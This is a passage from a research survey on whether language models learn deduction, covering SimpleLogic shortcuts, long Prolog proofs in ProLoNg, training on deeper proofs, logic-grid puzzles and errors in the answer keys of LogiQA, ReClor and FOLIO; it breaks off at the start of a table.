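But "some other procedure" could still involve a lot of deduction. On labels-first problems, the rules-first model scored 99.3% at depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3. A model that could usually chain three or four rules, but failed more often as proofs got longer, would score similarly. Zhang and colleagues reply that even on shallow problems of its own kind BERT never quite reached 100%, as one would expect of a model that relies on statistics. This argument is weak, because the shortfall is a few tenths of a point and the labels-first model did reach 100.0% at depths 0 and 1. Their better evidence is that, after the switch, the labels-first model solved only 66.9% of one-step problems. Even this figure is uncertain, because Enström and colleagues got 92.5% with the same training settings. At depth 2 the model did badly in both experiments (53.0% and 64.5%).

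A model can also fail on new problems for reasons that have little to do with deduction. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on rules-first problems with every step of the forward chaining written out. The networks failed when the test problems used symbols that were not in the training data, even though the logic was the same.

Part of the cause was the way the networks stored symbols. Each symbol has a vector, a list of numbers that the network uses both to read the symbol and to write it. An unseen symbol is never the right output during training, so training pushes the vectors of all unseen symbols in similar directions. Meanwhile weight decay, a standard technique that keeps shrinking a network's numbers, wears away their differences. For a simple form of training, Lazić and colleagues prove that each step multiplies the distance between two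 such vectors by at most

1 − *η*(*λ* − *r*²*p*)

Here *η* is the size of the training step, *λ* is the strength of weight decay, *r* limits the size of the network's internal output, and *p* is the highest probability the network gives to either symbol. Once *p* is small enough, the factor drops below 1, and the vectors move closer together until the network can hardly distinguish the new symbols. The networks handled new symbols after three changes: a component that copies symbols straight from the problem, more varied symbols in training, and freezing or regularly resetting the vectors. A tester who saw only the original failure might have concluded that these networks couldn't apply rules.

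The failed transfer shows that BERT didn't learn a general procedure for SimpleLogic, though it may still have learned some deduction. The result shows even less about other models, because BERT was small by present standards, trained only on the answers "true" and "false", and had to answer without writing any steps.

Making a model larger doesn't seem to be enough. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, generated 3,600 new problems in the style of SimpleLogic, with depths from 0 to 11. GPT-4.1, which is far larger than BERT but doesn't reason at length before answering, got 64% of them right. GPT-5 got 100%, even when strings of random characters replaced the adjectives. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Statistical features rarely determine an answer completely, so they can't plausibly explain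 a perfect score on 3,600 problems. Another reasoning model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 93% with ordinary words. Writing the intermediate steps is slow, however. GPT-5 took about 90 hours on a set of problems that GPT-4.1 finished in half an hour.

Enström and colleagues tested the other two explanations on a model about the size of BERT. They trained one version to write out a whole proof and then the answer, but it still took shortcuts. After training on rules-first problems, it scored 75.2% on labels-first ones, while their BERT, which gave only answers, scored 84.7%. A second version worked one step at a time. At each step it named the next rule to apply, a program applied the rule and updated the list of facts, and the model read the new list. This version scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test problems, and more than 99% of its proofs had no faulty or missing step.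 Its few errors were mostly copying mistakes, such as leaving out a condition or writing "courageous" for "fearless".

As with ProofWriter's iterative model, the program kept track of the facts derived so far. The network learned only to find a rule whose conditions are all among the known facts. The number of rules in the problem doesn't help with that, which is probably why the shortcut disappeared.

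### Deduction without written steps

Can a network learn to do the whole deduction internally, as the hand-built BERT does? *Opening the Black Box*, a survey from 2026, describes the number of layers as the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. Vompa and Tammet studied the question directly. They trained small networks from scratch on rules-first problems up to depth 6 and tested them on labels-first problems. A plain network with 8 layers scored 56.8% when it answered directly, so the old failure was still there. They then made three changes to the training:

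- They added edited copies of the problems. A program changes a few rules or facts so that the answer flips, and usually adds decoys so that the counts stay about the same. This avoids the waste of filtering. It cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02.
- They let every word of the problem draw on every other word. In most current language models a word can draw only on earlier ones, which is awkward when a rule comes before the fact it needs.
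- They trained the same network both to answer directly and to write out the forward chaining. While answering directly it could not see the written steps, so any benefit had to come through the shared weights.

The scores on labels-first problems, in per cent, were as follows:

| Network | Direct, depth 0–6 | Written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
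| 8 layers, plain | 56.8 | 81.1 | 48.2 | 64.9 |
| 8 layers, all three changes | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 24 layers, all three changes | 99.3 | 99.6 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| 128 layers, all three changes | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Training on one kind of problem can therefore produce a network that solves the other kind without writing out any steps, at least up to the depth it trained on. This contradicts the pessimistic reading of SimpleLogic, that learning from examples always ends in shortcuts. However, the trained networks needed 24 layers to get above 99% on six steps of deduction, while Zhang and colleagues' construction needs only 8. A smaller network may have weights that solve these problems, even if training can't find them.

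Extra layers did not help without the training on written steps. Networks with 16 and 32 layers scored 53.9% and 61.6%, below the 65.6% of an 8-layer network with the same two other changes. When Vompa and Tammet added the edited problems to the plain network's training and changed nothing else, its accuracy on ordinary rules-first problems fell from 87.9% to 55.7%, apparently because it learned almost nothing once it could not rely on shortcuts.

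On problems deeper than those in training, writing out the steps was usually still more accurate than answering directly. One exception was rules-first problems with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12, where the 128-layer network scored 88.9% answering directly and 81.0% with steps. The length of its written proofs may have lowered its accuracy.

Vompa and Tammet also looked for traces of deduction inside the networks. At each word of a problem, they read from the internal state whether the network represented that statement as provable. In deeper networks, these readings agreed more closely with what followed from the facts, including for intermediate statements on the way to the query, which is the pattern forward chaining would produce.

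Forward chaining may not be the only method the networks use. When every rule had a single condition, an 8-layer network settled on its answer after roughly log₂(depth) layers, or about three layers for a proof of depth six. That is too fast for forward chaining, but possible if the network joins rules. For example, "if big, then rough" and "if rough, then green" combine into "if big, then green", and each round of joining doubles the number of proof steps covered. With three conditions per rule, the network needed about as many layers as the proof had steps. Vompa and Tammet treat these accounts as interpretations, since the readings show what information is present but not how the network uses it.

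Some shortcuts may also survive the editing. The number of rules whose conclusion is the query still had a correlation of 0.13 with the answer, and a network might learn to recognise edited problems and treat them differently. These were also toy networks, and each word came with a tag marking it as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion, so they had less to work out from the text than BERT did.

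General-purpose models do much worse when they don't write out their steps. Vompa and Tammet gave SimpleLogic problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters and told them to answer immediately. Their accuracy on labels-first problems was about 50% from depth 2 onwards. One of these models, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% on both kinds of problem when it could write out its steps.

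## How long a chain of deductions can current models follow?

Some current models can follow about 20 deductions almost without error when the problem is short. They fail much more often when a proof needs hundreds of steps and the rules are scattered through a long text. RuleTaker and PrOntoQA stop at five steps, too few to show where models start to fail. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces ProLoNg, a benchmark of 2,400 problems with proof depths up to 22. The median problem at that depth is 62,000 tokens long.

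### One route through a large tree

The problems are in Prolog, a programming language made up of facts and rules. Al-Negheimish and colleagues preferred it to English because it is unambiguous and gives a model little chance to rely on what it knows about the words. Here is a small program of the same kind, with words in place of ProLoNg's arbitrary symbols:

```
likes(X, Y) :- knows(Y, X), kind(X).
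knows(X, Y) :- big(X), rough(Y).
rough(X) :- young(X).
kind(alan).
big(bob).
young(alan).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between two conditions means "and". The first line means that X likes Y if Y knows X and X is kind.

Suppose the query is whether Alan likes Bob. A Prolog solver works back from the query to the facts, a method called backward chaining. Alan likes Bob if Bob knows Alan and Alan is kind. Bob knows Alan if Bob is big and Alan is rough. Alan is rough if he is young. The program lists as facts that Alan is kind, Bob is big and Alan is young, so the query is provable, with a proof depth of three. The only difficulty is that the first rule swaps the order of the names.

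ProLoNg never has two rules for the same conclusion, so the solver doesn't have to choose between rules or backtrack. To make an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for another pair of names, say Charlie and Dave, and changes a name in one of the copied facts. Each program comes with one provable and one unprovable query, so chance accuracy is 50%.

A typical rule has about two conditions, and each condition may need a proof of its own, so the programs grow quickly with depth. These are the medians:

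| Proof depth | Rules | Facts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,424 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

The proofs are wide trees that use every rule. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call them linear because each can be completed in only one way. A proof of depth 10 takes about 95 rule applications, and one of depth 22 takes about 2,400.

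### How the models failed

The test covered eight reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All of them scored close to perfect on shallow problems, so they could read Prolog, but most approached chance beyond depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high scores up to depth 16, but it fell to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about as well as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22.

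As the problems grew, most models answered "unprovable" more often, whether or not a proof existed. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. It would have scored slightly higher, at 50%, by giving that answer every time.

Many of the correct rejections had poor explanations. GPT-5.5 correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times at depth 22, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues compared its stated reasons with the fact that the generator had spoiled:

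| GPT-5.5's explanation | Answers |
|---|---|
| Named the missing fact | 34 |
| Blamed something that was in fact provable | 21 |
| Vague or incomplete | 15 |
| No explanation | 14 |

The 21 answers in the second row are clearly right for the wrong reason. The other 29 are harder to judge because OpenAI releases only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and the model may have found the missing fact without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 also did the sorting, with a manual check of 10% of the problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning is fully visible, and only 11% of its correct rejections mentioned the missing fact.

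When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query, it typically started the proof correctly but then reported that a fact was missing when it was in the program. The two Qwen3.5 models mostly failed by running out of output tokens before reaching an answer, sometimes on programs of only about 2,500 tokens.

### Length or depth?

Deeper ProLoNg problems are also longer, with a correlation of 0.97 between depth and length, so either could be the cause of the failures. A first statistical analysis attributed the failures almost entirely to length, but it could not reliably separate the two effects because they are so highly correlated.

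Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked queries of different depths about each one. In the small program above, "Alan likes Bob" has depth three, "Bob knows Alan" has depth two and "Alan is rough" has depth one, all with the same text. Four models with downloadable weights took this test. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent:

| Proof depth | Original programs: accuracy | Original programs: tokens | Shared programs: accuracy | Shared programs: tokens |
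|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1 | 133 | 85.5 | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 197 | 83.3 | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8 | 351 | 77.3 | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5 | 690 | 76.5 | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3 | 1,329 | 74.7 | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8 | 2,543 | 68.3 | 2,604 |

At depth 0 the model only has to look up a fact, but a longer program still lowered its score by almost 14 percentage points. When the text stayed the same, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered the score by another 17 points. A new statistical analysis gave standardised effects of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, so both matter by comparable amounts.

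This control is good, but it doesn't fully isolate depth. A deeper query needs more rule applications, so part of the depth effect may come from the size of the tree. The extra text is irrelevant to a shallow query, so the length effect includes distraction. The control also stops at depth 10 and about 2,600 tokens, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still doing well.

The number of steps is easier to measure in short problems. Even there, a problem labelled "five steps" may have a shorter solution. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) therefore counts mandatory steps, which are those that every possible proof contains, given a stated set of inference rules. ProofWriter's depth-5 problems have 4.7 mandatory steps on average, close to their label, while depth-5 problems from FLD×2, another synthetic set, have only about two.

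They then built problems in which every intended step is mandatory, and tested three models with downloadable weights. These are the percentages of correct answers on problems where the statement follows from the premises or contradicts them:

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
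| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |

A chain of 13 to 20 steps is therefore not too long for current models in general, though gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, can't follow one. Its errors resemble those on ProLoNg. When it was wrong, it usually answered that the premises neither proved nor disproved the conclusion, and in every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise it reported missing was in the text. Its accuracy also fell as the number of steps rose among problems with fewer than 15 premises, so this kind of failure doesn't require a long text.

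### What small errors add up to

A model can know a rule of inference perfectly well and still fail on a long proof. As an illustration, suppose that it applies a rule correctly 99.9% of the time, that its errors are independent, and that one error ruins the proof. The probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete only about 37% of 1,000-step proofs, assuming its errors are independent. A sharp drop in accuracy on longer proofs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model hasn't learned the rule of inference.

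Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to some level *s*. If *p* is the reliability of each step, the answer is about

ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

steps. At 99.9% reliability, the success rate falls to one half after about 693 steps. At 99.99% it takes about 6,931, so an improvement that is hardly visible on short problems makes the model reliable for ten times as long.

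Sinha and colleagues treat the assumption of constant, independent errors as a simplification, and their experiments show that it often fails. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Although the task required no planning, the best of the smaller models that answered without written reasoning fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models made more mistakes after the experimenters put false totals into the record of earlier turns, but Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing first did not. In a version where models received all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

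Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a proof containing an invalid inference and then reject the same inference when they see it alone. This is hard to explain if the model doesn't know the rule.

Accumulated errors might explain the ProLoNg results. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would complete about 91% of the median-sized proofs at depth 10, 51% at depth 16 and 16% at depth 20. If it answered "unprovable" whenever a proof went wrong, and got all the unprovable queries right, it would score about 58% at depth 20. On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's actual score of 67% would require only slightly higher reliability, about 99.94% per step.

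But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini probably abandoned the full proof instead of making a mistake while working through it. Each wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, and only a little more as the problems grew. At depth 22, that is about eight tokens per rule application, which is hardly enough to write out the proof.

The experiment capped output at 64,000 tokens for most models and about 82,000 for the Qwen models. Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a higher cap might raise the scores. It would probably help the Qwen3.5 models, which kept writing until they hit the limit, but it is less likely to help models that stopped at a third of their allowance. Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that current models lack a robust version of backward chaining. That seems fair if the method includes carrying on to the end, but the results don't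 show that the models can't apply a single rule.

### Training on deeper proofs

If models fail partly because they tend to stop early, training might change that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested this with ScaleLogic, a generator of multiple-choice problems in simple English with invented words. The model reads a set of facts and rules and must pick the one statement out of four that follows from them. The generator builds a complete proof for each statement, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one premise in each, so the wrong options look nearly as well supported as the right one. Random guessing would score 25%.

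Six large models did badly on the deeper problems without special training. GPT-4o scored close to chance by depth 8, and the reasoning models' scores fell markedly beyond depth 12. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for each correct answer. After training on proofs no deeper than 14, it scored 40% at depth 28. Only one of the six large models, with 397 billion parameters, did as well.

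This result is easy to overrate. It is 15 points above chance, and the large models answered just 30 problems at each depth, so 40% means 12 correct answers. Unlike the large models, the small one had also been trained on this kind of problem. Training helped it follow longer chains, but its accuracy still fell to about chance at three times the depth it had trained on.

The cost of moving the limit depends on the logic. Wang and colleagues counted the training steps *T* needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth *D*, and found that

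*T* ∝ *D*^γ

Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed when the only rules were "if-then" rules with a single condition (γ = 1.05). Adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" raised γ to 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as much training.

In the simplest setting, where each proof is a chain, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% accuracy on problems up to depth 96 after 80 training steps. A proof of that depth takes about as many rule applications as a ProLoNg proof of depth 10, where most of the much larger models were starting to fail. The comparison is loose, since ProLoNg's proofs branch and its models weren't trained on such problems, but it shows that depth alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The result also supports Wang and colleagues' view that failures on long proofs don't come from a fixed limit of the architecture, at least over the range they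 tested.

Since the training rewarded only the final answer, the model might have learned to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked this at depth 8, on problems with all the logical words. They used a theorem prover to test about 89,000 statements in the written reasoning behind correct answers, and 94.6% of them followed from the problem. In 89.4% of the correct answers, the model's earlier statements were enough to establish its final choice. GPT-5.5's explanations on ProLoNg were much worse, but its proofs there were also far larger.

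### When the solver also has to search

ProLoNg has only one route to follow. In a logic-grid puzzle, the solver may have to assume something, find that it leads to a contradiction, and go back. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 such puzzles. Each has a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, drink, hobby and so on, with clues such as "The musician drinks tea". With *N* houses and *M* attributes, the number of possible arrangements is

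(*N*!)^*M*

Three houses with three attributes allow 6³ = 216 arrangements. Four houses with five attributes allow 24⁵, or about 8 million, and six houses with six attributes allow about 10¹⁷.

A model solved a puzzle only if it filled in every cell correctly. The percentages of puzzles solved, by number of arrangements, were as follows:

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
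|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues reported that most models struggled with puzzles that had more than about 10 million possible arrangements, and called this a "curse of complexity". Long written reasoning helped far more than model size. The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, still solved most puzzles in the third group, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better there than a 70-billion-parameter version. The o1 figures are slightly inflated because they are the best of three runs.

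The number of arrangements is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a good solver doesn't list them. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often the solver Z3 had to backtrack. Puzzles that required no backtracking could usually be solved by forward chaining alone. A large puzzle also doesn't necessarily involve a long chain of deductions. Juran and colleagues examined cells that a solver can fill in by repeatedly applying the clues, and 71% of them had no mandatory step, mostly because the same clues led to the answer in several ways.

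Wang and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on ScaleLogic at depth 8, with the full set of logical words, also raised its score on a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic from 64.7% to 75.1%. At least some of what the model learned was therefore not specific to ScaleLogic's sentences.

### A 17-million-line proof

In the same year that models got lost in ProLoNg, AI helped to prove some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies a proof of that hypothesis, a problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof in November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge made it with Claude.

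A proof of this size doesn't necessarily contradict the ProLoNg scores, because the working conditions were very different. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so mistakes can be fixed before later steps depend on them. On ProLoNg, a model had one attempt, no tools and nobody to point out that the fact it called missing was in the program. Human guidance can't be the whole explanation, though. Torres also mentions 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

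Mathematical proofs also differ from ProLoNg in that the hard part is usually finding an idea, whereas ProLoNg requires thousands of easy steps without an error. A model could be very good at finding ideas and still make mistakes in a long series of easy steps. There seem to be no published ProLoNg scores for models released after April 2026, so it is unclear how much newer models have improved at avoiding such mistakes.

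The weakness may matter little in practice when the rules are already in Prolog, because a model that can run code could pass the whole program to a Prolog interpreter. The interpreter solves even the largest ProLoNg problems in about half a second.

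## What do human-written questions such as LogiQA and FOLIO measure?

Most arguments come in ordinary prose, which a reader has to interpret before deducing anything from it. A Prolog interpreter can help only after somebody has written the rules in Prolog. Several benchmarks therefore use questions that people wrote for other people to answer. These questions measure a mixture of reading, background knowledge, judgement and deduction, in proportions that vary between benchmarks.

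### A civil service exam

For *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) collected 13,918 questions from China's National Civil Servants Examination. They removed duplicates, questions with pictures or tables, and questions without exactly four options, which left 8,678. Five professional English speakers translated these from Chinese, and three proofreaders checked the translations.

They sorted the 867 test questions into five types of reasoning. One question can belong to several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column gives the accuracy of RoBERTa, the model from the RuleTaker experiments, after training on LogiQA:

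| Type | Typical wording | Share of questions (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | "all", "some", "no" | 30.8 | 55.0 |
| Sufficient condition | "if P, then Q" | 27.6 | 17.1 |
| Necessary condition | "P only if Q" | 24.7 | 19.3 |
| Disjunctive | "either P or Q" | 18.5 | 22.7 |
| Conjunctive | "both P and Q" | 21.3 | 22.0 |

RoBERTa scored 35.3% overall on LogiQA, where random guessing would score 25%. Three postgraduate students averaged 86% on 500 of the questions. RoBERTa had scored 99% on RuleTaker. The difference could be due to LogiQA's natural language, but it could also be due to its small training set of about 7,000 questions.

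Liu, Cui and colleagues also tested RoBERTa without the paragraph that comes with each question, and its score fell from 35% to 28.9%. They took this as a sign that the questions and options alone contain few clues to the answer. The evidence is weak, because a score of 35% had little room to fall.

In 2023, Liu, Liu and colleagues released LogiQA 2.0 (*Logiqa2.0 dataset*), which added a natural language inference task to the multiple-choice one. The inference task gives the model a single conclusion to judge, so the model can't find the answer by comparing four options.

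### What one question demands

Here is a new question in the style of LogiQA:

> The town library opens on a Sunday only if at least two librarians are on duty. Whenever there is a Sunday concert in the park, all the librarians but one spend the whole day in the audience. Last Sunday the library opened. Which of the following can be concluded?
>
> A. There was no concert in the park last Sunday.
> B. If two librarians are on duty next Sunday, the library will open.
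> C. The library has more visitors when there is no concert.
> D. All the librarians were on duty last Sunday.

The answer is A. The deduction takes only a few steps. The library opened, so at least two librarians were on duty. It therefore can't be that all but one were at the concert, which means there was no concert.

But a solver needs more than deduction. "Only if" means that two librarians are required for opening but don't guarantee it, and anyone who reads it as "if" will choose B. The solver must also supply the unstated fact that a librarian who spends the day at a concert isn't on duty, because A doesn't follow without it.

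A solver can also choose A by rejecting B, C and D, without working through the deduction. C is plausible but has no support in the text, and D is a stronger claim than the text justifies. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of deduction, and a wrong one may come from misreading "only if" or missing background knowledge.

### Strengthening and weakening arguments

Other exam questions ask which option, if true, most weakens an argument. Suppose the library has lost a third of its Sunday visitors since the concerts began, and the mayor concludes that the concerts are driving readers away. A good answer would be that the next town's library started opening on Sundays in the month the concerts began.

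This is not a deductive question, because the mayor may still be right. The new fact only makes the conclusion less likely. In terms of probability, an option weakens the argument if

P(concerts are to blame | fewer visitors, option) < P(concerts are to blame | fewer visitors)

and the option that "most weakens" it is the one that lowers the probability furthest. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's objection to the distinction between deduction and induction applies here as well, since the ranking would follow mathematically if the question supplied the probabilities. Exam questions don't supply them. The solver has to rely on a general sense of why libraries lose visitors, and the answer key assumes that sensible people will agree.

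*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) collects 6,138 questions, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, the admission tests for American business and law schools. In its test set, 20.7% of the questions ask what would strengthen or weaken an argument, and 8.4% ask for an explanation of a puzzling situation. Only 4.6% ask what follows from the premises, and 3.0% ask for an assumption that would make the argument valid. Other types are partly deductive, such as spotting a flaw (11.7%) or finding an assumption that the argument needs (11.4%). ReClor therefore mainly tests how well a model judges arguments, and a high score is weak evidence of skill at deduction in particular.

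ReClor also contains shortcuts. Yu and colleagues trained five models on the answer options without the passage or the question. The models averaged about 42% to 43% on the test set, where chance is 25%. One small clue is length, since correct options average 23.1 tokens and wrong ones 21.8.

Yu and colleagues trained each of these models four times. They put a question in an "easy" set if any model answered it correctly in all four runs. This set contained 440 of the 1,000 test questions. Given the full text, a large RoBERTa model scored 75.5% on the easy set and 40.0% on the rest. Ten graduate students, who answered ten questions each, scored 57.1% on the easy set and 67.2% on the rest.

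The easy set probably includes many questions without any giveaway. Random guesses would rarely be right four times in a row, but runs of the same model tend to give similar answers. A model with a fixed, meaningless preference among options would get about 250 of the 1,000 questions right every time, and each of the five models got 200 to 245 right every time. The average of 42% is much better evidence of shortcuts than these counts.

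ReClor and LogiQA don't measure quite the same mix of skills. Training a small RoBERTa first on English reading exams for Chinese school pupils raised its ReClor score from 48.5% to 53.0% but left its LogiQA score at about 35%. Ordinary reading skill may matter more on ReClor, or the translated LogiQA questions may have been too hard for the model with or without this training.

### Stories paired with logic

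In *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue that LogiQA and ReClor mix different forms of reasoning, and set out to test deduction alone in natural English. They paired every sentence with a formula in first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if", as well as relations between things.

In one of their stories, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and he doesn't belong to any of the first five types. The model must classify each of several conclusions as true, false or unknown:

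- "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, because that is the only type left.
- "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, because the story rules it out.
- "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown, because the story never mentions Joey.

Under RuleTaker's closed-world assumption, the statement about Joey would count as false.

FOLIO has 487 stories and about 1,430 conclusions, which took 980 hours to write and check. The writers, mostly computer science students and researchers, based 304 stories on random Wikipedia pages. For the other 183, a program chained syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) into templates, which the writers filled in with realistic content. When a deduction relied on unstated common knowledge, reviewers added it as a premise. For the library question, they would have added that a librarian at a concert isn't on duty. Models also don't have to pick the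 best of several options, so FOLIO comes closer than LogiQA to measuring just reading and deduction.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers on the test set, where always answering "true" would score 38.5%:

| Solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, large version, trained on FOLIO | 62.1 |
| GPT-4, shown eight examples | 64.2 |
| GPT-4, also writing out its reasoning | 68.9 |
| GPT-4 with a logic solver (Logic-LM) | 78.1 |
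| People without training in logic | 61.8 |
| People with training in logic | 96.0 |

In Logic-LM, GPT-4 only translates the story into logic, and a program makes the deductions. Logic-LM's higher score suggests that GPT-4 lost many of its points on deduction when it worked alone. Schoelkopf and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4's errors supports this. In about 65% of the errors, the model couldn't construct a correct chain of reasoning for a complicated problem, and in another 25% it made a wrong inference within the chain.

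GPT-4 scored 75.4% on the Wikipedia stories and 53.1% on the template stories. Conclusions in the template stories usually require more premises (five to eight, compared with one to five), which may fully explain the gap. Schoelkopf and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 had seen texts like the Wikipedia stories in training.

Computer science students who knew first-order logic scored 34 points higher on FOLIO than high school and community college students without that training. Both groups were native English speakers. FOLIO therefore tests not only careful reading but also knowledge of how logicians use words like "some" and when to answer "unknown", although the trained group may also have been better at tests in general.

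### When the answer key is wrong

FOLIO's answers should be as certain as RuleTaker's, because a program can derive each one from first-order logic formulas, but only if those formulas are correct. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the 73 stories and 202 conclusions in FOLIO's validation set, which researchers often use for testing. Two reviewers with a background in logic each examined half of the set and then cross-checked the other half.

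They corrected the label ("true", "false" or "unknown") of 17 conclusions, or 8.4%. Errors in the formulas were far more common. Of the 275 stories and conclusions, 117 (42.5%) had an incorrect formula. A story counts as incorrect if any of its sentences has a wrong formula, so the rate per sentence is lower, roughly 18%.

Some of the errors are typos. In one story about a school club, the formulas contain "Studen" for "Student" and "bonne" for "bonnie", the name of a club member. A person would ignore this, but a solver treats "bonne" and "bonnie" as two different people. More often, a formula is well formed but has a different meaning from the sentence it translates.

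Of the 275 items, 49 (17.8%) contain a sentence with more than one defensible reading, and 37 of those 49 also have an incorrect formula. For example, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not allow an animal that is both. In the original formulas, "some pets" sometimes means at least one pet and sometimes at least two.

Brunello and colleagues then asked three models to translate FOLIO's sentences into logic, and scored them against the original and the corrected formulas. These are percentages of correct translations, not of correct answers to FOLIO's questions:

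| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 |

When scored against the original formulas, the three models were within 3.4 points of one another. After the corrections, Gemma 4 was almost 13 points ahead of the next model. Some of this gain may come from the instructions, since the models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use. But errors in the reference translations can also hide a good model's advantage, because a correct translation earns no points when the reference is wrong.

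Of the 202 original true, false or unknown labels, 17 are wrong, so a perfect solver would score 185 out of 202, or 91.6%. A model that made 6 mistakes on the 185 correctly labelled questions but matched 10 of the 17 wrong labels would score 189, or 93.6%, and rank above the perfect solver. If the labels were corrected, that model would score at most 186, or 92.1%, and the perfect solver would score 100%.

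Any model that scores above 91.6% on the original validation set must agree with some faulty labels. It might do so because it misreads sentences as the original writers did, or because it has memorised the labels. With only 202 questions, a score of about 92% has a standard error of roughly 2 points even if every label is correct, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between two models may be due to chance.

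Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of LogiQA. Its exam questions were written by professionals, which should reduce errors, but a few of the answers look doubtful. One question defines children's products as "any products intended for play or use by children" aged 12 or under. The option marked correct is comic books for children of about 10, but milk powder for infants also fits the definition, unless food doesn't count as something children use.

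The human scores roughly indicate how common such cases could be. Liu, Cui and colleagues set LogiQA's human ceiling at 95%, counting a question as solved if any of the three students got it right. On the other 5%, all three students disagreed with the key, either because the question was hard or because the key was wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers benchmarks in general, concludes that questions without one stable best answer are poorly suited to ranking models.

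### Newer models on exam questions

Scores on LogiQA itself, or on FOLIO's true, false or unknown task, are hard to find for the newest models. The closest substitute is LogiEval, a collection of 6,235 questions from the Chinese civil service exam, the LSAT, the GMAT and other tests. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, used it to test seven reasoning models from 2025. All seven scored between 78.7% and 81.4%. By type of reasoning, the ranges were as follows:

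| Type of reasoning | Questions | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
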